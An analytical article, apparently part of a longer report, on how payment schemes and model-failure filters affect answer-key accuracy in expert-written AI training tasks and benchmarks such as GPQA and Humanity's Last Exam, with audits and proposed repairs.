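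The same half-hour check would be worth far more to the laboratory buying the task. If a flawed task wastes all of the $2,400 in computing that Mechanize estimates a laboratory spends on each task, the check is worth an average of $480 to the laboratory, 24 times what it costs the author. Paying the author an extra $20 would not solve the problem, because the author could take the money and skip the check. Paying a second expert to solve the task independently is safer, because the laboratory can see whether the second answer matches the key. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went further and tied its writers' bonuses partly to whether other experts agreed with their answers.

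The threat of removal could also make the check worthwhile. In this example, reviewers catch a flaw in one task out of 20, so the check pays off if being caught costs the author at least $400. Losing a month's work could easily cost that much. But the threat encourages care only if authors believe that flaws are the reason people get removed. Contractors on Bianet's project worried that one badly rated task or one missed midnight update could end their work, and someone who expects to be removed for missing a message will watch Slack when they should be checking the chemistry.

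### Experiments on pay and quality

Experiments with online workers support parts of this reasoning. For *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one experiment, participants put traffic-camera images in chronological order at different rates of pay. Those paid more sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attributed this partly to anchoring, meaning that people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded.

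In their other experiment, some people earned money for each word they found in word puzzles, and others for each puzzle they completed. The second group did better work for less money. Paying for the whole job done properly may therefore be better than paying for each part, though a word puzzle is easier to check than an expert's task because the computer knows which words are in it.

Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins, Siddharth Suri and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan tested bonuses for quality in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). In randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, bonuses improved work such as proofreading, where a person who looks longer finds more mistakes. The exact quality threshold made little difference, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice. Bonuses had no effect on other jobs, and the researchers concluded that bonuses work only where extra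 effort produces better results. A bonus could therefore help with misplaced decimal points, because a task writer who recalculates will usually find them. A chemist who misunderstands a reaction will probably repeat the mistake when rechecking, so review by a second chemist would help more than any bonus.

Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers expected requesters to reject very poor work, even when nobody had promised a bonus for quality, so ordinary pay already gave them some reason to be careful. Outlier's right to withhold pay could likewise improve its data if the platform predictably withheld it for careless tasks.

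*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), by Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka, tested the multitask model more directly in a field experiment that offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. Among workers on a flat base wage, output rose a great deal and quality fell sharply. Among those already on piece rates, output rose a little and quality did not change, which suggests that they had already given up most of the quality they would trade for speed.

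None of these experiments used doctors or mathematicians who write questions. Experts paid $100 an hour may care more about their reputations than someone sorting pictures for a few cents, and they can usually do other paid work if a project would require them to be careless. But their mistakes are harder to see. A vendor could cheaply test whether time limits affect the quality of experts' work by giving half its writers unlimited paid time, keeping the rest on a time limit, and having other experts solve a random sample of tasks from both groups.

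### Undisclosed use of language models

Paying per task also rewards authors who let a language model do the writing. If a model cuts the 90-minute chemistry problem to 30 minutes, a $60 task pays $120 an hour instead of $40. Under hourly pay, authors gain from the shortcut only if they bill for time they didn't work, for example by leaving the timer running.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to condense the abstracts of medical papers had used a language model. They looked for pasted text in keystroke records and ran the summaries through a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the share at about 30%. Asking people not to use a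 model and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that roughly in half. However, the summaries of people who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential terms.

A newer figure is similar. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, reported using such tools to answer open-ended survey questions. The share today could be higher, because people may under-report a habit that researchers dislike and the models have improved greatly since the data were collected.

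These figures come from online crowd workers, and the share of doctors who paste in their rubrics may be different. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI but gave no number. Outlier may be able to produce one. The European complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow its workers and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. If this is accurate, Scale holds the kind of record that Veselovsky's group used, for many more people.

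The harm depends on what the model wrote. If a pharmacist uses a language model to tidy a question's grammar, the question probably improves. If the model supplies the answer key, the key may contain a mistake that models commonly make. The experiment with replaced keys suggested that training can tolerate some keys of this kind. But a reviewer who consults a similar model would see the error confirmed, so it may be more likely to survive review than an author's own mistake.

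### The case for output targets

Vendors still have good reasons to pay for output. Under hourly pay, an author who takes three hours over a problem earns twice as much as one who finishes an equally good problem in 90 minutes. A vendor that has agreed a price per task with a laboratory loses money on the slow author and cannot predict how much the batch will cost. A common time allowance also makes it easier to compare people. If two lawyers have 90 minutes for the same kind of task, the vendor can learn something about them from how often reviewers approve each one's work. Paying for output also removes the incentive to idle, which matters when authors work at home and the vendor cannot see whether they are working.

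Evidence from another trade suggests that paying by the piece can raise output substantially. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved from hourly pay to payment per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from the company having a larger share of fast workers. Quality did not fall, partly because installers whose work failed had to redo it in their own time and pay for the new glass.

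Safelite could rely on this rule because a customer with a leaking windscreen complains, and the company knows who fitted it. A wrong answer key has consequences for its writer only if a reviewer or the buyer finds the error and the vendor traces it back. A vendor that wants to pay by the task without losing quality would have to re-solve a sample of the finished tasks and hold the writers responsible for their flaws. It would also have to tell the writers what they got wrong, which Outlier declined to do when it closed R's account.

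## GPQA: paying question writers for answers other experts can confirm

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. They had other experts re-solve every question and tied part of the writers' pay to the result. They wanted the questions for experiments in which people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Such experiments need answers that experts can trust and that clever non-experts cannot look up. GPQA is a test set, so its error rate is not direct evidence about private training tasks, but a vendor could copy the method.

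### From draft to finished question

The writers held or were studying for doctorates in the subjects they wrote about. Each question had four options, one correct, and came with the writer's explanation. A second expert in the same field answered it without seeing the key, then read the writer's answer and explanation and commented. The writer revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it, so a physicist might get a chemistry question. They could take as long as they liked and search the web, but they could not use a language model.

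Expert validators solve each question from its text alone. If the answer key is wrong, they will usually reach a different answer, and if the wording allows two answers, they may object. A reviewer who has already read the author's reasoning is less likely to notice either problem.

In a later post on New York University's website, Rein estimated that writing a question took roughly 30 minutes, each expert validation 15 and each non-expert attempt 20. That makes two hours per question, including 90 minutes of checking. At nearly $100 an hour on average, the whole set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. The team collected 546 questions, so each cost about $220, near the bottom of the usual price range for a training task. The two independent expert validations alone would cost about $50, a small fraction of what Mechanize estimates a laboratory spends on computing for each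 task.

The project was limited by more than money. Rein wrote that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already, so the project had to appeal to their interest in testing AI. It also had only one round of revision, so nobody fixed faults that the last expert found.

### What the bonuses rewarded

Rein and colleagues paid everyone a base amount plus bonuses that depended on other people's answers. A writer earned a bonus when expert validators chose the writer's answer and another when non-expert validators did not. Both groups of validators earned bonuses for answering correctly.

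A writer who writes a careless answer key loses the bonus for expert agreement. The pharmacist who entered 0.4 instead of 4 would lose it, because another pharmacist would answer 4. GPQA's writers knew that two other experts would answer every question, so they had much more reason to check their keys than the chemist in the earlier example, whose reviewers missed most flaws.

The easiest way to earn that bonus is to write an easy question, but the bonus for questions that non-experts get wrong removes that incentive. On its own, the non-expert bonus would reward bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, for example, a non-expert who finds the true answer is marked wrong, and the writer gets paid. The expert bonus discourages this because experts will usually miss a trick question or one with a wrong key too.

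A bad question can still earn both bonuses if most specialists in a field share a misconception. The validators will confirm a key based on it, and an outsider who reads the right paper will be marked wrong. The scheme also depends on keeping writers and validators apart, since a writer who knew the validators could send them the answers.

Samuel Bowman, one of GPQA's authors, had worked on a similar scheme for *QuALITY* (2021), a set of questions about long passages of text. *QuALITY* hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, and paid bonuses for questions that readers with plenty of time answered correctly and readers who had to skim got wrong. Including bonuses, writers averaged $21.05 an hour. GPQA used the same idea but compared people with different levels of expertise instead of different amounts of time.

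The validators' bonuses have a different weakness. They are paid for matching the writer's key, so a validator who suspects an error earns more by guessing what the writer meant than by giving the true answer. Honest validators can still report the error in their comments, which the researchers read, but the count of matching answers will make some faulty questions look sound.

Paying solvers for their overall score creates another problem. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), which tested models and people on questions about research papers, describes a base payment of $3 to $6 per question. Solvers who scored 80% or more overall received a bonus equal to the base payment for each correct answer, and those between 60% and 80% received half as much. At $5 a question, someone who got 80 out of 100 right would earn $900, and someone who got 79 right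 would earn $697.50. A solver near the 80% threshold could gain about $200 from one more correct answer, which is a good reason to get help from someone else. GPQA awarded bonuses for each question separately, which avoids this jump in pay but rewards a random guess a quarter of the time.

The non-experts' effort mattered because a question can look "Google-proof" if nobody seriously searches for the answer. They averaged more than 35 minutes per question, which Rein attributed to large bonuses and their own interest. Interest probably explains much of that effort. The non-experts were right 34% of the time, only nine percentage points better than blind guessing. If they valued their time at $100 an hour, 35 minutes was worth $58, and the bonus would have had to be about $650 for a nine-point better chance of winning it to justify the time, though they could not know the odds in advance.

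Unlike Outlier, GPQA also paid its checkers at rates comparable to its writers'. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a set of questions about AI papers, went further. Its annotators earned 30 yuan for each question they wrote and could earn bonuses of 30 or 60 yuan, depending on the stage, for verifying questions well.

### Why validators missed

Expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time across all the questions the team collected. They can miss it for several reasons, so the 35% disagreement rate is not necessarily as alarming as it looks.

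Suppose the validator, a second pharmacist, answers the dosing question wrongly. The question may be flawed, perhaps because the writer left out the strength of the vial. It may be sound but outside the validator's experience, as when a community pharmacist gets a question about anaesthetics. Or the validator may have misread milligrams as micrograms. All three cases look the same in the results, but only the flawed question needs fixing.

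Rein and colleagues separated some of these cases by reading every expert response. In a quarter of the mismatches, validators said outright or made clear in their comments that they had made the mistake. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, and adding that to 65% gives 74%, which Rein and colleagues use as their estimate of the share of questions with an uncontested answer. The other 26% include both bad questions and hard ones in unknown proportions, so 26% is closer to an upper limit on the share of flawed questions than an estimate of it.

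The adjustment relies on what validators said after reading the writer's explanation. Some may have accepted a wrong answer because the writer explained it confidently, and others may have been too proud to admit a mistake.

A question discussed in Rein's NYU post shows the difficulty. It concerned Kraus operators, the matrices physicists use to describe how noise changes a quantum system. One validator wrote, "I made a careless mistake, indeed", explained how to find the answer by elimination and said they liked the question a lot. Under the counting rule, this admission was evidence that the question was sound. But the other validator pointed out that the wording was wrong, because Kraus operators belong to a process that acts on a state, not to the state itself. That comment came after the only round of revision, so the wording stayed. Rein also acknowledged a wrong coefficient in one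 of the operators.

A physicist told Rein that the intended option could still be worked out despite the error, because only that option had the required mathematical properties. Such an error does little harm in a test, since a good physicist still gets the mark, but in training it would reward a model for ignoring part of the question.

### The Diamond subset

The main version of GPQA has 448 questions, but developers mostly report scores on Diamond, a smaller set of 198. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes Diamond as the questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. According to Rein, a question also qualified if one expert answered correctly and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

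Requiring two experts to match the answer key should remove most flawed questions, but the number removed depends on how often experts match a bad key. The table shows the result if 20% of the collected questions were flawed, the experts' overall agreement with the key was 65%, as in GPQA, and the two experts erred independently.

| How often an expert matches the key of a flawed question | Flawed before checking | Flawed among questions with one match | Flawed among questions with two matches |
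|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, by chance | 20% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| 50%, because experts share some of the writers' mistakes | 20% | 15.4% | 11.7% |

A second expert's match cuts the share of questions with wrong answer keys by about two-thirds if experts match wrong keys only by chance, but by only about a quarter if they often share the writer's mistakes. In the latter case, a third or fourth expert from the same field would also help less than you might expect.

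The double check also rejects sound questions. In the first row, experts answer sound questions correctly 75% of the time, so both are right on only 56% of them, and the rule rejects the other 44%. The sound questions that pass are the ones specialists find manageable, so Diamond is clean partly because it is easier for specialists.

Selecting for questions that non-experts get wrong slightly raises the share of flawed questions, because non-experts rarely match a wrong key. In the first row, the share would rise from 2.7% to about 3.2%. The effect is small because the experts have already removed most of the wrong keys, a protection that a model-failure filter lacks when used alone.

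Rein put the share of Diamond questions with an objectively correct answer between 74% and 100%. The lower figure would hold if a double match were no evidence that a question had such an answer. He thought false matches were rare but called this an untested intuition. To measure how often they occurred, he would have had to go through each question with its writer and validators together to see whether they had understood it the same way.

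### What later scores reveal

When GPQA came out in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, where guessing scores 25%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, Google reported 86.4% and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a difference well within the standard error of 2.6 points. At the start of September 2026, the top scores in *GPQA Diamond*, a table by the model-testing company Vals AI, were 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 95.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, on a site that compiles scores from elsewhere, lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and credits the result to an Epoch AI run in October. That score is only about two questions better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

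These scores give a rough check on the answer keys. Rein suggested treating expert agreement as a ceiling. A model that scores above 74% on the complete set may be learning to predict the writers' mistakes as well as to do science. If a model answered every sound question on Diamond correctly and matched flawed keys only by chance, a score of 95.45% would mean that at most 12 questions, or 6%, were flawed. If 26% were flawed, that model would score only about 80%.

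So the bottom of Rein's range now looks much too pessimistic, unless models are matching wrong answer keys. They might be, because the questions have been public since 2023, and a model that saw them during training could repeat a wrong answer from memory. A model could also have learned the misconceptions that a graduate-level question writer is likely to hold.

Answer keys can also be checked by comparing the answers of many models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each solver's ability and each question's difficulty, to flag keys that may be wrong. It flagged 874 of 19,164 questions from several test sets, or 4.6%. Of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, it flagged six, or 3.6%, and only one was among the 200 most suspicious. Experts who re-marked other expert-written sets found far more errors.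 *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter physics set, and faults in the question or key for 86 of 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. However, those reviewers read each question closely, and a statistical method cannot detect an error that every model shares.

The six flagged questions are not necessarily wrong either. Weaker models tend to answer them almost at random, while stronger models tend to agree on the same "wrong" option. This pattern could come from a clever decoy, which GPQA's writers had a financial reason to supply, or from a wrong key when only the stronger models can find the right answer. One of the six asks which of four pitfalls in genomics, such as mixing up versions of the reference genome, are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. Two genomics researchers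 could easily disagree about that from their own experience. The audit treated all of GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts could not judge them. At Rein's 15 minutes per validation, getting two experts to answer all six would take three hours in total.

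## Humanity's Last Exam: accepting only questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a public test of 2,500 hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI released it in early 2025 because the best models were scoring above 90% on older tests. GPQA's team had asked other experts to solve each question, but here the main requirement for a new question was that leading AI models get it wrong. Vendors of private training tasks use similar rules, but the organisers of this test published how many questions passed each stage, so outsiders can work out how such a rule affects the answer keys.

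### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Unlike GPQA's bonuses, neither reward depended on a second expert reaching the same answer.

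An author submitted a question, an answer key and a written solution. Software then tested the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. GPT-4o marked the answers against the key. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model picked the correct option, since that might be luck. When models reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged authors to change the question, for example by adding more options.

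The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, adds that about 6,000 were still candidates after expert review. The organisers chose the 2,500 public questions from these, along with a private set that they hold back to detect models that have memorised the public ones.

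Reviewers had a graduate degree in their field, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. According to the instructions, a review would take three to five minutes. Reviewers were supposed to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. A reviewer who doubted the answer could mark the question "unsure". In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the best questions using a scale based mostly on difficulty, interest and academic level. A question that any model had answered correctly counted as borderline.

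Three five-minute reviews take 15 minutes in total, the time Rein estimated a single expert would need to validate one GPQA question. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam are also much harder to check. One published sample asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two objects in an abstract branch of mathematics, and few mathematicians could confirm the answer in five minutes. So the reviewers could remove vague, trivial or badly formatted questions, but they usually had to trust the question writer's answer.

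### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose the pharmacist who entered 0.4 instead of 4 had submitted the dosing question to Humanity's Last Exam. Six models would answer 4, the software would record six failures, and the question would go forward as exceptionally hard, even though the models' answers were a reason to check the pharmacist's.

The size of this effect depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts with a wrong key, *a* the probability that models fail a draft with a wrong key, and *b* the probability that they fail a sound one. A share *ea* of all drafts is then both wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − *e*)*b* is both sound and accepted. The share of wrong keys among the accepted drafts is

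*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 draft questions, 50 (5%) have a wrong answer key. If models fail 98% of those 50 and 15% of the other 950, then 49 questions with wrong keys and about 143 with correct keys go forward. Wrong keys then make up about 26% of the accepted questions, compared with 5% of the drafts. If better models fail only 5% of the drafts with correct keys, about 48 of those go forward, and the share with wrong keys rises to about 51%.

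Stronger models make the problem worse because they change *b* but barely change *a*. A better model solves more of the sound drafts, so fewer of them pass the filter, but it doesn't get better at guessing the pharmacist's 0.4. If a model could answer every sound question, the filter would reject all of them and accept only flawed drafts.

The 98% is also an assumption, and it is probably too high for some kinds of mistake. If the models make the same mistake as the author, their answers will match the wrong key and the filter will reject the question. The filter therefore gives some protection against authors who copy their keys from a chatbot, because similar models would often give the same answer.

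Human review reduces the share of wrong keys, but it has to be very good to undo the effect. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, *ea* in the formula becomes *ea*(1 − *c*). In the table, 5% of drafts are still wrong and *a* is still 98%.

| Sound drafts that models fail | Wrong keys with no review | Review catches half | Review catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
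| 50% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 15% | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| 5% | 51% | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 84% | 72% | 34% |

Even with the same reviewers and authors, a review process that worked well when models failed half the sound draft questions would let through many more errors a few model generations later.

The published numbers don't determine *b*, because the 70,000 figure counts attempts rather than drafts. The 13,000 questions that passed the filter are 19% of those attempts, almost the same share as in the first example. But an author could try a question, see a model solve it, reword it and try again. If the average draft took two attempts, there were 35,000 drafts and the filter accepted 37% of them. With the same 5% of wrong keys, about 13% of the accepted questions would have wrong keys before review, instead of 26%. The formula therefore shows how the filter raises the share of wrong keys, but it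 isn't enough to calculate the error rate of the finished test.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) measured the same effect on a much simpler set, in which people had labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Of the 45 examples whose labels a 70-billion-parameter model found least likely, 75% were mislabelled, as were 67% of a wider group of 136. The researchers were using the model to choose test examples, and these errors spoiled the result. A 7-billion-parameter model did not cause this problem in the same setting, which fits the prediction that stronger models pick out more errors.

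### FutureHouse's audit of the chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, tried its tools on the exam in 2025 and found some of the questions puzzling. It then checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no image, using its literature agent, Crow, and independent specialists in the two subjects (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The literature supported about half the official answers. Another 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, contradicted peer-reviewed papers, and about 20% depended on how one read the question.

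One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases don't include it. This looks like a flawed trick question. The models would have named a gas that occurs in nature, and the filter counted that as failure.

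The answer key to another question could mislead someone in a hospital. The question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the key was one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit only to single-dose vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an opened ampoule immediately. FutureHouse traced the likely mistake to a slide in a presentation for a pharmacy regulator, and noted that AI research tools often reach the same wrong answer from that slide. Training on this key would reward a model for giving bad advice about medicines.

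FutureHouse blamed the organisers' demand for questions that models fail, arguing that it had encouraged "gotcha" questions that confused both writers and reviewers. This is plausible even if the writers were not careless. If models fail 15% of sound drafts and review catches nothing, wrong keys in 6% of drafts would be enough to produce wrong keys in 29% of the questions that pass the filter. If review catches half the wrong keys, the starting rate would have to be about 11%.

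The 29% is still not an exact error rate, because an answer can contradict one paper and be right, and the 3.7-point margin does not cover mistakes in judging the literature. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, since some of its agent's "wrong" answers would become right if the answer keys were wrong. But it published its reasoning on several questions, and the ampoule case rests on a document that anyone can read. It also released *HLE Bio/Chem Gold*, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

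### The organisers' recheck

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response and added their own figures. These measure disagreement among experts, which is related to the number of wrong answer keys but not the same.

The organisers report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. Students from leading American universities solved a sample of questions in full, and the organisers passed each objection between the students and the question's author until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with common faults found in this first round, such as answers that depended on rounding. The 15.4% comes from a second round on a new sample. Each sample had 300 questions according to the preprint and 200 according to the *Nature* version. Neither sample size can give exactly 15.4% with a whole number of questions, so the organisers may have dropped some questions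 or adjusted the result.

The 18% and 25% both come from a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, but they use different counting rules. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author could reply to their objections. About 18% of the questions remained in dispute afterward. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%. Phan and colleagues say the second rule is close to FutureHouse's method, which would explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

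They have good reasons to prefer several reviewers. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Experts in medicine also often disagree legitimately, as HealthBench found with physicians.

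The author's right of reply has a drawback, because authors had prizes and co-authorship at stake and a reviewer who hears a confident explanation may give way, as some of GPQA's validators may have done. The defence based on unpublished experiments also works less well for training than for testing. If only the author can confirm an answer, a laboratory has to trust the author to tell a model's correct answer from a wrong one. A disputed question is therefore a poor source of reward even if the author turns out to be right.

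After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report, with help from the question's author where necessary. They removed questions that a model could answer only with a web search, if a person could also find the answer easily online. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update as people found problems. Private training sets can't benefit from public error reports in the same way.

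### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check all 2,500 questions. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, including its Qwen team, which develops language models. They judged separately whether the question, the answer and the written solution were sound.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the three parts. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's experts then accepted a question unchanged only if they found positive evidence that both the question and the answer were right. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested more, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals. Anything they could not settle went into an "uncertain" group.

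The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, and others repaired notation, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain were not all wrong. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so the uncertain group partly reflects the limits of the auditors' expertise. They could not decide about most of the answers they examined in engineering and the humanities.

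Among the revised questions, incorrect answers made up around 70% of the answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine; the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. One question concerned a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, but the corrected answer was the midbrain, where that nerve begins. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions.

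Zhai and colleagues then ran several models on the old and new versions of the questions without images, five times each. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 40% to 48%. The gain came from the questions whose wording or answer had changed, on which GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%.

These two gains can be used to estimate the share of questions that needed a change affecting scoring. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the overall gain equals the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the test. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, so the share is 26%. The estimate is the same for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. This share is a better guide to the exam's scoring errors than the 1,143 revisions, although it includes notation repairs and leaves out any errors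 among the uncertain questions.

The corrections also weaken Phan and colleagues' finding that models often reported high confidence in wrong answers. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 with the corrected version. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from confident, correct answers that the original key had marked wrong.

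These gains may be circular, because the prompt for the repair model included earlier answers from other models and the experts could see what the models proposed. If the experts sometimes accepted a popular wrong answer, scores would rise without the key improving. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made every final decision and did not treat agreement among models as proof. An independent team could test whether this happened by re-solving a sample of the changed questions without seeing the old or new key.

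A fourth check covered physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions that required several steps of physical reasoning and had an exact answer. It found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. The earlier review found faults in a much larger share of physics questions, 86 of 202, partly because it also counted faults in the questions themselves.

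| Check | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | sample of the public set | experts disagreed after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | experts disagreed after the author's reply | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | the same questions | at least one expert dissented | 25% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | literature contradicted the answer | 29% |
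| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | answer wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | questions without images | wording or answer changed | about 26%, from the score gains |

The figures are not directly comparable, but every check of this public test found that at least one question in seven was wrong or in dispute. A private training set collected under the same filter could have fewer such questions if the buyer paid for a thorough check of the answers, or more if the filter used stronger models.

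### The case for the filter

The filter remains in use because easy tasks are worth almost nothing to the people who pay for them. A test can hardly rank the leading models if they all score above 90%, which was the problem the organisers set out to solve. A training task that the model always solves teaches it nothing and still uses computing time, so a laboratory has good reason to reject such tasks before training starts.

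The filter also saves experts' time. Reviewing all 70,000 attempts for five minutes each would have taken more than 5,800 hours. Testing the questions on models first reduced the number to 13,000 for very little money.

A filter that requires every model to fail is less suited to training than to testing. The signal in GRPO is strongest when the model solves a task about half the time. If each of six models had a 50% chance of solving a question, all six would fail it only 1.6% of the time, so the filter would discard nearly all of the most useful training tasks. A question that each model solves 5% of the time would get through the filter 74% of the time. A laboratory would do better to run its own model on each task many times and keep the tasks with intermediate solve rates, which would also select less heavily for wrong answer keys.

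### Repairs

A buyer can screen for wrong answer keys directly by having a second expert solve each question independently, as in GPQA. Suppose the second expert's answers match 10% of the wrong keys and 75% of the sound ones, and the buyer keeps only the questions where they match. In the first example, the share of wrong keys would fall from 26% to about 4%, but the buyer would lose a quarter of the sound questions. In the example with stronger models, the share would fall from 51% to about 12%.

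One such solve for each of the 6,000 candidates would have cost the organisers about $150,000 at GPQA's 15 minutes per question and roughly $100 an hour. At an hour per question, which seems more realistic for research-level work, it would have cost $600,000, more than the prize pool. There may also be only a handful of people in the world who could solve some of the questions.

The filter concentrates wrong answer keys even when the keys are checked first. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test built from past examination papers, used official answer keys and had people verify 68,214 questions against the original documents. It then removed duplicates and every question that any of four models could answer, which left 3,466. If 1% of the verified questions had still had a wrong key, and nearly all of those had passed the filter, they would have made up about 19% of the final set. Official keys and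 careful checking probably kept the true figure well below that, but a filter this strict requires almost perfect keys.

A cheaper option is for the buyer to accept a task that models fail at first only if they reach the keyed answer at least once in, say, 64 further attempts. A sound question that a model solves 5% of the time would pass 96% of the time. A question with a wrong key so odd that the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts would pass only 6% of the time. *FUSE* (2026), a study of ways to pick the best of 50 responses, applied a similar filter to Humanity's Last Exam. It used 649 of the questions and left out every question with no correct response, because no method of choosing could beat another on those.

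The rule works badly for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. A model that guesses among five options will match a wrong answer key one time in five, so 64 attempts will almost certainly include a "success". The problem is milder for short numerical answers, but a model could easily guess any small number, such as the answer to a sample question about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The rule also rejects sound questions that no current model can solve, which is a loss for a test but not for training with GRPO. The experiment with coding tasks also showed that dropping only the never-solved tasks leaves in the flawed tasks that a model sometimes passes.

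Comparing the models' answers with one another takes the least work, since the filter has already collected them. If five of six models answer 4 and the answer key gives 0.4, someone should check the key. The organisers asked reviewers to double-check that the models had answered wrongly, but the stated reason was that the automatic marking sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer. The organisers could have used the same data to look for wrong keys.

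When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove the key wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a manual inspection of 27 questions from tests in which the key names the better of several responses. The questions were chosen because every model that generated answers had disagreed with the key. Some keys were wrong. In one mathematics question, all the approved solutions had miscopied a continued fraction, and the rejected one had copied it correctly. Other questions were matters of opinion, such as whether accurate flashcards in the wrong format were better than less accurate ones in the right format. Agreement with the key is also weak evidence that the key is right, since AI research tools repeat the ampoule mistake.

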